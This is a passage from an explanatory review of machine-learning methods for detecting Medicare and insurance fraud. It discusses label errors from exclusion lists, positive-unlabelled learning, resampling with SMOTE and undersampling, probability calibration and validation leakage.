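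The public list makes the choice harder. Treasury's Do Not Pay (2026), a service federal agencies use to check whom they are paying, notes that the public version shows only one ground for each excluded party, even when several apply. A doctor convicted of both drug offences and fraud might be listed only under the drug offence, and so not be labelled as fraud.

Some researchers do not filter LEIE exclusions by their grounds. *Impact of the composition of feature extraction and class sampling* (2022) labels a Part D record fraudulent if its NPI appears anywhere in the LEIE, and non-fraudulent otherwise. The rule therefore labels a dentist's records fraudulent even if the dentist was excluded for defaulting on a student loan.

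Matching by NPI loses more cases because, according to HHS OIG's *Exclusions FAQs*, many excluded people and firms have no NPI. CMS began assigning the numbers in 2006, and OIG began adding them to its records in 2008. The downloadable list also omits Social Security and employer identification numbers, so researchers cannot use those to match the rest. Some of the unmatched, such as the owner of an equipment company, would never appear in billing data under their own names. But if the company billed Medicare under its own NPI and the list names only the owner, the company's records will count as legitimate.

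Another gap in the medical equipment file is that it has records for the doctors who ordered the equipment but not for the suppliers who billed for it. The catheter suppliers in GAO's example would therefore add no fraud labels to the file, even after being excluded.

The dates cause another kind of error, because Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's fraud label covers every year before the exclusion ends. They calculate the end year by adding the minimum exclusion period to the starting year. Suppose a podiatrist bills honestly from 2013 to 2015, invents visits from 2016 to 2018, and receives a five-year exclusion in 2018. The exclusion ends in 2023, so all six years of records are labelled as fraud, and the labels for 2013 to 2015 are wrong. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar state their assumption that billing before an exclusion is fraudulent. Most of the fraud labels probably depend on this assumption,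 because federal programmes do not pay providers while they are excluded.

### Restoring the providers who left the list

The LEIE names only providers who are currently excluded. After an exclusion ends, a provider can apply for reinstatement, and the Inspector General's office removes the name if it approves the application. Earlier researchers downloaded the latest list and matched it to years of old billing data. If they downloaded it after 2018, a doctor who committed fraud in 2013 and regained billing rights in 2018 would look legitimate in every year of the data, including 2013.

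Johnson and Khoshgoftaar corrected this with the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. They retrieved the list as it stood each January from 2013 to 2019 and combined the copies. This raised the number of known fraudulent providers from 4,355 to 5,046. The usual method had therefore mislabelled 691 providers, nearly 14% of those in the combined list.

They expected the old errors to have hurt classification but did not compare scores under the two sets of labels, so how much the correction helped is unknown. The correction also leaves the other gaps in the labels. Part B has only 3,954 labelled records, so at least 1,092 of the 5,046 providers contribute no fraud label to it. If the last copy dates from January 2019, anyone whose exclusion began later still counts as legitimate, including providers who were committing fraud in 2018 and had not yet been caught.

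### Fraud that never reaches the list

An exclusion is strong evidence that something was wrong, because it follows a conviction, a licensing decision or a finding by the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG). In most discretionary cases, OIG first sends the provider a notice and allows 30 days to respond, and it says a notice does not always lead to exclusion. The provider can also appeal to a judge, though most exclusions take effect before any hearing.

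The same process keeps much fraud off the list, because somebody has to notice the fraud, and investigators have to choose the case, gather evidence and prove it. Johnson (2022) writes in *Addressing Highly Imbalanced Big Data Challenges for Medicare Fraud Detection* that dedicated task forces investigate the most severe cases, and that manual detection cannot have a widespread impact among millions of providers. The list is therefore weighted towards overt fraud that prosecutors could prove. A supplier that bills for thousands of undelivered braces is much easier to catch than a doctor who exaggerates one office visit in five.

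Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, argue that excluded-provider labels are often incomplete. They did not train on labels, but ranked hospitals by how unusual their 2017 Medicare billing was. They used three detectors. The first looked for high spending per patient after allowing for medical history and location, the second looked for rare patterns of diagnosis codes, and the third compared each hospital's billing codes with those of similar hospitals. They then combined the three rankings into one with a voting procedure.

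To check their ranking of suspicious hospitals, Shekhar and colleagues searched thousands of Department of Justice press releases for the names of hospitals in fraud cases. About one hospital in 20 appeared in them, compared with 21 of the 50 ranked most suspicious, which is about eight times the overall rate. Counting the other 29 as errors would give a precision of 42%. The researchers argue against this reading because the department's cases reflect its opportunities and limited capacity, and they treat 21 as a lower bound on the number of fraudulent hospitals found. Some of the 29 may be fraudulent and others may treat unusual patients, but the press releases don't show which.

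### Flags as labels

Other data sets take their labels from flags, which software or an investigator puts on a claim or provider to mark it for review. A flag records a suspicion, and the review may find fraud, an innocent coding mistake or nothing. A label fixed before the review cannot reflect its outcome.

Even completed audits contain mistakes. *Identification of Misclassified Medicaid Audits* (Rodriguez and Ahmed, 2025) describes how auditors of Medicaid, the public insurance that US states run mainly for people on low incomes, can mark a proper claim as an overpayment. Causes include transcription errors, biased judgement and, increasingly, faulty algorithms. Rodriguez and Ahmed know of no public audit data with the false positives marked, so researchers cannot look up how common these errors are.

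Users of the Kaggle set copy a provider's flag onto its individual claims, which creates many more label errors. If only 50 of a flagged hospital's 1,000 claims were false, 950 of the copied labels would be wrong. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a measured precision of 100% on the hospital's claims but a true precision of 5%.

A model can also reach a near-perfect score by learning the rule that produced the labels. Suppose an insurer's software flags every provider who averages more than 20 services per patient, and a researcher uses those flags as fraud labels. A decision tree can separate the two classes completely with a single split at 20, so it will score 100% on validation data while only duplicating the insurer's existing software. The score is not a result of overfitting, and putting different providers in the training and validation data would not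 lower it, because the same rule produced the labels in both.

Investigators leave subtler patterns in the labels. If a team concentrated on home health agencies for several years, a model trained on its cases would learn to treat home health agencies as suspicious, and the pattern would hold in validation data from the same team. High validation scores on flags are therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher knows how the flags arose and keeps the features behind them out of the model. Users of the Kaggle labels cannot make that check because the labels' origin is unclear.

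### Random, class-dependent and feature-dependent errors

Wrong labels of any origin are called label noise. How much harm they do depends on which cases receive them.

| Type of noise | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the case | A data-entry fault reverses one label in 1,000 |
| Class-dependent | Whether the case is truly fraudulent | Investigators miss 90% of all frauds, whatever their type, and accuse no honest provider |
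| Feature-dependent | The details of the case | Investigators catch half of fake suppliers but few doctors who upcode |

Class-dependent noise is easiest to analyse. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) defines it as noise in which the two classes have different error rates, but the features have no effect on those rates. Let a be the chance that a fraudulent case carries a legitimate label, and b the chance that a legitimate case carries a fraud label. If p(x) is the true chance of fraud for a case with features x, the chance that it carries a fraud label is

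q(x) = (1 − a)p(x) + b(1 − p(x)) = b + (1 − a − b)p(x)

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, q(x) rises whenever p(x) rises. A model that learned q(x) exactly would therefore rank cases in the right order, though its scores would be wrong as probabilities. Random noise is the special case in which a equals b. With feature-dependent noise, a and b vary between types of case, so the model can also rank cases in the wrong order.

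A ranking that is correct in theory may still be hard to learn from real data. Suppose a million cases include 500 frauds, all labelled correctly, and 1% of the legitimate cases are mislabelled as fraud. That produces 9,995 false fraud labels, about 20 for each true one, so only 4.8% of the fraud labels are correct. If the 1% error rate applied to the frauds instead, five frauds would be mislabelled as legitimate.

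The false labels also make the test scores misleading. A classifier that flagged exactly the 500 frauds would have a measured recall of only 4.8% (500 / 10,495). One that reproduced all 10,495 labels would score perfectly, even though 95% of its flags would fall on legitimate cases.

Automatic flags could plausibly mark 1% of legitimate records as fraud by mistake, but that error rate is far too high for the LEIE. Only 0.0456% of Part B records are labelled as fraud, so even if every one of those labels were wrong, the error rate among legitimate records would be below 0.05%. A large share of the 3,954 fraud labels could still be false, but unlabelled fraud is probably the bigger source of error in LEIE data as a whole.

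### Learning from labelled frauds and unlabelled cases

One response is to stop treating providers outside the list as honest. Positive-unlabelled learning treats labelled cases as positive (here, fraudulent) and allows that unlabelled cases may be fraudulent or honest. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed how to recover the true probability of fraud under one strong assumption.

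The derivation is short. For a case to carry a label, it must be fraudulent and somebody must have caught it. The chance of a label is therefore the chance of fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud with those features receives a label:

p(labelled | x) = p(fraud | x) × p(labelled | fraud, x)

Elkan and Noto assume that the last term is the same number, c, for every fraud. Dividing by it gives

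p(fraud | x) = p(labelled | x) / c

A researcher can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled cases from unlabelled ones and then divide its scores by c, the fraction of frauds that are labelled. If enforcement catches one fraud in ten, c is 0.1, and a provider with a score of 0.02 has a 20% chance of being fraudulent. The same division corrects the prevalence, so if c were 0.1 for the Part B records, the true prevalence would be 0.456% instead of 0.0456%.

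The uncorrected scores already give the right ranking, because dividing every score by the same number does not change their order. But an accurate uncorrected score cannot exceed c, because even a certain fraud has only that chance of being labelled. If c is 0.1, the common cut-off of 0.5 would flag nobody.

Elkan and Noto also offer a way to retrain the model. They include each unlabelled case twice, once as a fraud with weight w and once as a legitimate case with weight 1 − w. If g is the case's score, then

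w = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g)

For the provider with a score of 0.02, w is 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 18%. This is slightly below 20% because investigators have already caught some of the frauds with similar features, so fewer remain among the unlabelled.

The method needs a value for c, which Elkan and Noto estimate as the average score of the labelled cases in validation data. They demonstrated this on artificial data with 500 positive points and 1,000 negative ones, labelling 20% of the positives. Using a validation set with only 20 labelled points, they estimated c at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

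That success may not carry over to Medicare. The estimate is exact only if honest providers never have the same features as the labelled cases. If they do, the labelled cases' average score falls below c, and dividing by that average exaggerates the amount of fraud. Upcoded claims look just like honest ones, so a large overlap is likely. The scores also have to be accurate probabilities, and Elkan and Noto note that scores from decision trees generally need an extra correction step first.

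The miss rate was also hard to estimate in recent work on tax fraud. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) models Greek energy firms and treats those without a confirmed offence as unlabelled. In an artificial example with 30 frauds, 10 of them hidden, the true miss rate was one third. The model estimated 0.230, close to the average of 0.238 that the researchers had assumed before fitting it, so the data had added little. The model's ranking of firms in real audit data was more encouraging. Inspectors had already revisited two of the six highest-ranked firms and found both non-compliant, and the tax authority chose the other four for inspection, but two confirmed cases prove little.

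### Why enforcement breaks the assumption

A constant c means that labelled frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Bekker and Davis (2018) surveyed the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and found that most methods rely on this assumption, known as "selected completely at random". They also describe a more general case, in which a fraud's chance of being labelled, called the propensity score e(x), depends on its features.

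Selection of this kind is common. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that labelled cases may be those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives undiscovered fraud as an example of unlabelled positives, and adds that more active users of a service are more likely to receive labels. Similarly, Medicare providers that bill for huge sums are probably more likely to be investigated.

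When investigators catch some kinds of fraud more often than others, a classifier trained on their labels can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of equipment suppliers with a certain billing pattern are fraudulent, and investigators catch 40% of those frauds. Then 4% of the suppliers are labeled fraudulent. Among doctors with another pattern, 30% upcode, but investigators catch only 5% of them, so 1.5% are labeled. A classifier that learned these rates perfectly would rank the suppliers well above the doctors, even though fraud is three times as common among the doctors. Dividing both scores by the same c would not change the order.

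Dividing each score by its propensity, the share of that type of fraud that investigators catch, would fix the order, since 4% / 0.4 is 10% and 1.5% / 0.05 is 30%. But nobody knows these propensities for Medicare. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods either require estimates of them or make overly restrictive assumptions about how cases get labels.

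Bekker and Davis show that a classifier trained on selectively labelled cases can still rank billers correctly if the chance of a label always rises with the probability of fraud. This might hold within one specialty, where the most extreme billers are both the most likely to be committing fraud and the most likely to be investigated. It is less plausible across specialties, because the choice of cases also depends on the amount of money at stake, whistleblower tips and how easily prosecutors can prove intent.

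### Measured precision can be too low and measured recall too high

An imagined set of 1,000 frauds, 200 blatant and 800 subtle, can illustrate the effect on a published score. Investigators have caught half of the blatant frauds and 2.5% of the subtle ones. A classifier flags 90% of the blatant frauds and 20% of the subtle ones, whether or not they are labelled as fraud.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
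|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Frauds with a label | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Frauds the classifier flags | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Flagged frauds with a label | 90 | 4 | 94 |

A researcher can see only the 120 labelled frauds. The classifier flags 94 of them, so its measured recall is 78%. Its true recall is 34%, because it flags 340 of all 1,000 frauds. Measured recall is too high because blatant frauds, which the classifier is good at finding, make up five sixths of the labelled frauds but only one fifth of all frauds. If investigators had caught a random 12% of all frauds, measured recall would have been about 34%, so unlabelled fraud does not bias recall by itself.

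Measured precision, by contrast, is too low. If the classifier raises 2,000 flags, its measured precision is 94 / 2,000, or 4.7%. But the researcher has counted another 246 flagged frauds as false alarms because they were unlabelled, so the true precision is 340 / 2,000, or 17%.

That calculation assumes that every fraud label is correct. Flagged providers who are labeled as fraudulent by mistake raise the measured precision, so it is lower than the true precision only when the flags include more hidden frauds than wrong labels. This seems likely for the Part B model, since about 3,350 of its flags match a fraud label and 371,000 do not. Even if all 3,350 labels were wrong, hidden fraud in just over 0.9% of the remaining flags would make the true precision higher than the measured one.

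The AUC is much less sensitive to hidden fraud, provided the labelled frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Suppose 1% of unlabelled records are fraudulent. A labelled fraud would rank above one of these hidden frauds only half the time on average, so a true AUC of 0.96 would be measured as 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.955. Selective labelling can raise the measured AUC by far more than hidden fraud lowers it, because a model that cannot detect subtle frauds could still get a high AUC if tested only on blatant ones.

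### Experiments with wrong and repaired labels

*Learning from Highly Imbalanced Big Data with Label Noise* (2023) reports the main experiment on label noise in this field. Johnson, Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar used three health-care fraud data sets with millions of claims, in which the rarer class made up as little as 0.1% of cases. They added label errors in 29 combinations, varying the amount of noise and its split between the classes. They tested four learning algorithms on each combination, with six rounds of fivefold cross-validation.

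Fraudulent cases with legitimate labels did the most harm to AUPRC. Each such error removes one of the few known frauds the model can learn from. The LEIE also produces more errors of this kind than any other, through missing NPIs, reinstated providers and undetected fraud. This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a 1% error rate among legitimate cases swamped the true labels, because that example applied one rate to two classes of very different sizes, whereas the experiment divided a given amount of noise between them.

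Some algorithms did worse because they overfitted the noisy data. Simple regularisation, which limits a model's complexity, improved their performance at every combination of noise. The starting labels presumably had errors too, so the experiment measures the harm from additional noise and cannot show how the algorithms would perform with correct labels.

Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar (2024), in *Impact of Class Imbalance on Unsupervised Label Generation for Medicare Fraud Detection*, tried training a classifier without the original fraud labels. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Records that it reconstructs badly are unusual, so the researchers labelled the most poorly reconstructed records as fraudulent and trained a decision tree on these artificial labels. They used the original fraud labels only for testing. For comparison,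 they ran an isolation forest, a standard method that splits the data at random and looks for records that are quickly separated from the rest.

The researchers used 5.3 million Part D records and smaller samples made by randomly removing legitimate records. The table gives the AUPRC for each data set, using the number of artificial labels that worked best for that set.

| Prevalence | Isolation forest | Tree trained on artificial labels | Tree's AUPRC divided by prevalence |
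|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (all records) | 0.002 | 0.055 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.225 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.092 | 0.357 | 7 |
| 20% | 0.246 | 0.498 | 2.5 |

The tree scored higher than the isolation forest every time. On the full data, its AUPRC was 0.055, which is 80 times what random guessing would give and some evidence that providers with fraud labels bill unusually. The score is still low in absolute terms. Choosing the best number of artificial labels also required the real labels, and other choices gave scores as low as 0.029 on the full data.

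Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar conclude that performance improves as the data become more balanced. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, because the score expected from guessing rises with prevalence while the tree's advantage over guessing shrinks. Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar did not train a tree on the original labels, so the study cannot show whether artificial labels are better or worse than those from the LEIE.

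Rodriguez and Ahmed studied the opposite error, proper claims that auditors wrongly flag. They had no real audit data to test on, so they generated artificial samples of 150, 225 and 300 claims and added false positives at rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. They then applied three noise filters, programs that look for labels that differ from those of similar cases or from the predictions of several classifiers. They aimed to give a provider contesting an audit a short list of claims to recheck by hand.

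The filters' accuracy ranged from 87% to 99%. But wrong labels were rare in these samples, and if 3% of claims are false positives, a filter that marks no labels as wrong is 97% accurate. The filter that combined three classifiers did better than this, with accuracies of 98.7% to 99.3% at the 3% error rate. In seven of the nine settings, another filter, condensed nearest neighbour, was less accurate than marking no labels as wrong.

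## Resampling and its effect on scores and probabilities

Even if every fraud label were correct, a model trained on data like the Part B records would have very few frauds to learn from. Most of its scores would be close to zero, and at the common cut-off of 0.5 it might flag nobody. Many researchers respond by resampling, which means adding fraudulent cases to the training data or removing legitimate ones. Al-Ansary found several such methods in studies of health-insurance fraud.

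Resampling reliably makes a classifier flag more cases, but it is much less clear that it helps the classifier tell fraud from honest billing. It also distorts the predicted probabilities.

### Copying, discarding and inventing records

The training data in Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's 2019 experiments with neural networks contained 3,378,506 provider-year records from Part B, of which 1,085 (0.03%) had a fraud label.

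Random oversampling copies randomly chosen fraud records until the classes reach a chosen ratio. To get equal numbers of fraud and non-fraud records, Johnson and Khoshgoftaar needed about 3,100 copies of each fraud record, which doubled the training data to 6.75 million records. The copies contain no new information, and the method copies wrong fraud labels as often as correct ones.

Random undersampling keeps every fraud record and a random sample of the legitimate ones. Balancing the classes this way left only 2,170 records for training, so 99.97% of the legitimate records went unused. Researchers can also combine undersampling with oversampling, for example by discarding 75% of the legitimate records and then copying fraud records until the classes are equal.

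SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new fraud records. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, trace it to a 2002 paper that more than 34,000 later works cite. The procedure is short:

1. Take one fraud record, the seed.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other fraud records, usually five of them.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random as the partner.
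4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
5. Create a new fraud record that fraction of the way from the seed to the partner.

If x is the seed and y the partner, the new record is

x + λ(y − x)

Suppose there are four fraudulent providers, each described by services per patient and average charge in hundreds of dollars: A (20, 3), B (24, 5), C (28, 4) and D (60, 9). With A as the seed, the distances are √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 to B, √(8² + 1²) ≈ 8.1 to C and about 40 to D. If the method uses two neighbours, they are B and C. Say the random draw picks C and λ is 0.25. The new record is then (20 + 0.25 × 8, 3 + 0.25 × 1) = (22, 3.25), an imaginary provider with 22 services per patient and an average charge of $325.

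The distances depend on the units. If charges were in single dollars, the charge would dominate the distance, and C would be closer to A than B is. Researchers therefore usually rescale the features first.

Nobody checks whether honest providers also have 22 services per patient and charge $325. If provider A upcodes office visits and provider C bills for unnecessary tests, a point between them may describe ordinary honest billing, yet SMOTE labels it as fraud. Intharah and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the synthetic records SMOTE creates do not, in general, follow the distribution of the real minority class.

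### Class weights and a different cut-off

Class weights, one of two alternatives that leave the data unchanged, make each fraud count for more during training. A decision-tree leaf with one fraudulent record and 99 legitimate ones normally gives a score of 0.01. If each fraud has a weight of 99, the score becomes 99 / (99 + 99) = 0.5. For a single tree, this is equivalent to including each fraud record 99 times, but it needs no extra memory.

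The other option is to train on the original data and lower the cut-off. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's basic network flagged no records at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.0002, which they chose using validation data, it flagged 82.8% of the fraudulent records in the test data and 39.0% of the legitimate ones.

They also found that the best cut-off rose almost linearly with the share of fraud in the training data. With oversampling, it was about 0.01 when 1% of the training records were fraudulent, 0.24 at 20% and 0.45 at 50%. Resampling therefore largely raised all the scores, and lowering the cut-off can have a similar effect without resampling.

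### Early experiments on Medicare

In *The Detection of Medicare Fraud Using Machine Learning Methods*, Bauder and Khoshgoftaar (2018) used 37.1 million Part B rows from 2012 to 2015, of which 3,331 (0.009%) had a fraud label. They undersampled the legitimate rows to produce four class ratios and compared three learning methods. C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, had the best AUC, 0.883, with 80% legitimate and 20% fraudulent rows. The table gives C4.5's results at a cut-off of 0.5.

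| Legitimate to fraudulent | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 0.883 | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| 75:25 | 0.882 | 77.4% | 19.1% |
| 65:35 | 0.876 | 83.3% | 25.0% |
| 50:50 | 0.868 | 90.0% | 34.3% |

The AUC hardly changes, but recall and the false-positive rate both rise steeply. As with the neural networks, a larger share of fraud raises the scores, so more rows pass the fixed cut-off.

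Bauder and Khoshgoftaar preferred C4.5 to logistic regression because C4.5 missed fewer frauds, although the two had nearly the same AUC. But this advantage depended largely on the cut-off. Logistic regression trained at a 65:35 class ratio had a recall of 71.5% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%, almost the same as C4.5 at 80:20. They also made no comparison with the original class ratio, so the experiment could not show whether undersampling helped.

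The same two researchers later tested seven class ratios and six learning methods. A random forest of 100 trees did best, with an AUC of 0.873 at a 90:10 ratio. They concluded that keeping more of the legitimate data generally worked better than balancing the classes.

Johnson and Khoshgoftaar did include the original ratio, and they left their test data unbalanced. The table shows average results for 30 networks per method.

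| Method | Fraud in training data | AUC | Best cut-off | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03% | 0.806 | 0.0002 | 63 |
| Class weights | 0.03% | 0.808 | 0.476 | 65 |
| Undersampling | 1% | 0.812 | 0.011 | 2 |
| Undersampling | 50% | 0.803 | 0.497 | Not reported |
| Oversampling | 50% | 0.851 | 0.453 | 128 |
| Both | 50% | 0.851 | 0.522 | 31 |

Oversampling gave a clear improvement and class weights did not, although both methods increase the influence of each fraud by the same amount. The likely reason is that these neural networks updated after every batch of 256 records. At a prevalence of 0.03%, about 92% of batches contain no fraud, whereas oversampling puts frauds in every batch. A decision tree considers all its training records when it chooses a split, so the gain may not carry over to trees.

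Memorisation could also explain the result. The test set was a random fifth of the provider-years, so a network that had memorised a provider copied many times could recognise the same provider in another year.

### A higher AUC and a lower AUPRC

Those studies judged resampling mainly by AUC. Hancock and colleagues also measured AUPRC, which depends much more on the highest-ranked cases, and the two measures often gave conflicting results. The researchers undersampled only the training data and tested on data with the original class ratio. The results below are for Part B.

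| Fraud in training data | CatBoost AUC | CatBoost AUPRC | Random forest AUC | Random forest AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (original) | 0.897 | 0.136 | 0.989 | 0.905 |
| 1.2% | 0.912 | 0.151 | 0.991 | 0.808 |
| 10% | 0.930 | 0.117 | 0.988 | 0.563 |
| 50% | 0.931 | 0.059 | 0.975 | 0.263 |

Balancing the classes raised CatBoost's AUC by 0.034 but cut its AUPRC by more than half. The random forest's AUC fell slightly, and its AUPRC fell by 71%. The AUPRC of extremely randomised trees fell only from 0.950 to 0.935. As noted earlier, the high scores in the table may partly reflect recognition of providers, so the changes are more informative than the scores themselves.

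One plausible cause is the loss of unusual honest providers. Undersampling to equal classes keeps about one legitimate row in 525, so a rare specialty with 1,000 honest rows would contribute only about two to the training data. If its billing resembles fraud, the model is unlikely to learn that it is honest. The model then gives the specialty's honest rows some of the highest fraud scores, which lowers the AUPRC much more than the AUC.

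The same conflict appears outside health insurance. Kim and Hwang (2022), in *An empirical evaluation of sampling methods for the classification of imbalanced data*, tested seven resampling methods with eight learning methods on 31 data sets. On one data set of 590,540 card transactions, undersampling raised the AUC of linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, from 0.870 to 0.880 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.447 to 0.355.

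Resampling changed AUPRC statistically significantly in only 211 of the 1,736 combinations, and in 166 of those it lowered the score. Kim and Hwang did not test single decision trees, but they point out that many earlier studies in favour of resampling used them, so resampling may still help with such trees.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly sceptical too. In Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark, SMOTE's results depended on the measure. It did better than no resampling in 83.5% of the pairings of data set and learning method when measured by the geometric mean of recall and the true-negative rate, but in 49.7% when measured by AUC and only 34.3% by AUPRC.

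The geometric mean depends on the cut-off, and SMOTE improves it mainly by moving more cases above that cut-off. With random forests and gradient-boosted trees, choosing a better cut-off gave a geometric mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. Class weights performed about the same as SMOTE. SMOTE also lowered the AUC and AUPRC of TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained on artificial tables.

In *Future Internet Applications in Healthcare*, Fourkiotis and Tsadiras (2025) resampled the Kaggle insurance claims within the cross-validation folds. They combined SMOTE with a cleaning step that removes cases whose neighbours mostly have the other label. The resampling brought only "limited gains" once a neural network had compressed the features.

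### Correcting the probabilities

Half of the cases in a balanced training set are fraudulent, so a model trained on it gives scores that are far too high to use as fraud probabilities for the original data. If random undersampling was the only change to the data, the scores are simple to correct.

Take N cases with the same features, a share p of which are fraudulent. Undersampling keeps all pN frauds and a fraction b of the (1 − p)N legitimate cases. Among those that remain, the share of frauds is

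s = p / (p + b(1 − p))

A well-trained model will give this value as its score. Solving for p gives the probability in the original data:

p = bs / (bs + 1 − s)

Balancing the Part B records would mean keeping about 0.046% of the legitimate ones, so b = 0.0005 is realistic. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.1), or about 0.45%. The next table compares this with milder undersampling.

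| Score after undersampling | Probability if b = 0.0005 | Probability if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.45% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 33.3% | 90.9% |

An insurer that treated the uncorrected scores as probabilities could waste a lot of money on audits. Suppose an audit costs $500 and the insurer can recover the full $10,000 paid on a claim if it proves fraudulent. With a 90% chance of fraud, the expected recovery is $9,000, but with the corrected probability it is only about $45.

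The same formula works for random oversampling and class weights, with b equal to 1 divided by the number of copies or the weight. It is not exact for SMOTE, because SMOTE's new records are not copies of real ones. The corrected figure is always the chance that a case has a fraud label, so the true chance of fraud could be higher if some fraud went undetected.

The correction keeps the cases in the same order, since p rises whenever s does, so it cannot restore what a model failed to learn from the discarded records. It also magnifies small errors in high scores. In a forest of 100 fully grown trees, each tree normally votes either 0 or 1, so the scores move in steps of 0.01. With b = 0.0005, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 4.7% and a score of 1 stays at 100%, and the forest cannot produce any probability in between.

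Resampling tends to make predicted probabilities less accurate in both real and simulated data. Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in 470 of 636 comparisons. They also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), in which models trained without any correction for imbalance always had equal or better calibration than corrected models, and recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix the problem. Andersen and colleagues (2026) found consistently worse calibration after resampling in ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients.

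This evidence is mainly medical, and the effect may be larger or smaller on insurance claims. Method developers have rarely looked for this effect. None of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues examined in detail reported a measure of calibration.

### When undersampling is worthwhile

The best argument for undersampling is speed. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's networks trained more than 30 times faster on data undersampled to 1% fraud than on the full data, and their AUC was slightly higher. A team comparing hundreds of settings may reasonably use a smaller sample, then train the final model on more data. Some learning methods may be impractical on all 174 million Part D rows.

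Distorted probabilities matter less when an insurer needs only a ranking. A team with time for 200 audits can choose the 200 highest-scoring cases, whether their scores are 0.9 or 0.0045. But the right cases must still be at the top, and the Hancock results show that heavy undersampling can make the top of the ranking less accurate.

Mild undersampling looks safer. CatBoost scored higher on both measures when trained on data with 1.2% fraud, which used only about 16% of the available Part B rows, than when trained on all of them. The random forest's AUPRC fell by about 0.10 at the same ratio, so the right amount of undersampling depends on the model. A researcher can choose the amount by comparing AUPRC scores on validation data that keeps the original class ratio.

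### Resampling before the split

Resampling can also ruin the validation if researchers do it before they split the data. Suppose they copy each fraud record 3,100 times and then set aside a random fifth of the records for validation. On average, 620 copies of each fraud go into the validation data and 2,480 into the training data. A decision tree that has only memorised the frauds will then correctly classify practically all of them in validation.

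SMOTE causes a subtler version of the problem. In the earlier example, provider C might go into the validation data while the artificial record made from A and C goes into training, so the model trains on a point that contains information about C. Other artificial records end up in the validation data, close to the real frauds SMOTE made them from.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured how much applying SMOTE before splitting the data inflates scores. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled a random 10% as positive, so a valid test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it.

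Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt 11 published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public data set has 300 recordings, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Most of the studies had reported near-perfect results, but the team could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split. The table shows four of the 11 studies. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more records around the hardest cases.

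| Classifier and method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

The random forest's performance fell from apparently excellent to no better than guessing. Some papers omitted details, so the rebuilt versions may differ slightly from the originals, but small differences could hardly explain gaps this large. Correct oversampling raised the AUC in all 11 cases compared with no oversampling, but the gains were modest. For the random forest, the AUC rose from 0.438 to 0.470.

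The problem also affects fraud research. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kabane reproduced the effect on a well-known set of European credit-card transactions by comparing results with SMOTE applied before and after the split. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, also notes that resampling before the split inflates the AUC.

Resampling the whole data set before splitting it is a common mistake. From a random sample of 300 papers that applied SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications do this. Even among the 71 more specialised studies, 36 did not report whether resampling was confined to the training data.

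### Scoring on artificially balanced data

Random undersampling before the split creates no copies, but it leaves the validation data with far too high a proportion of fraud, which can greatly inflate precision, as the Part B example showed. On balanced validation data, Bauder and Khoshgoftaar's C4.5 tree, trained at a 50:50 class ratio, would have a precision of 72% and an accuracy of 78%. At the original fraud prevalence of 0.009%, only about one in 4,250 of its flags would match a fraud label.

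Bauder and Khoshgoftaar did not report precision, and it is unclear from their description whether the validation data kept the original ratio of fraudulent to legitimate cases. With other papers, readers can sometimes tell from the confusion matrix. If it contains roughly equal numbers of each, and fraud was rare in the source data, the researchers almost certainly balanced the validation data.

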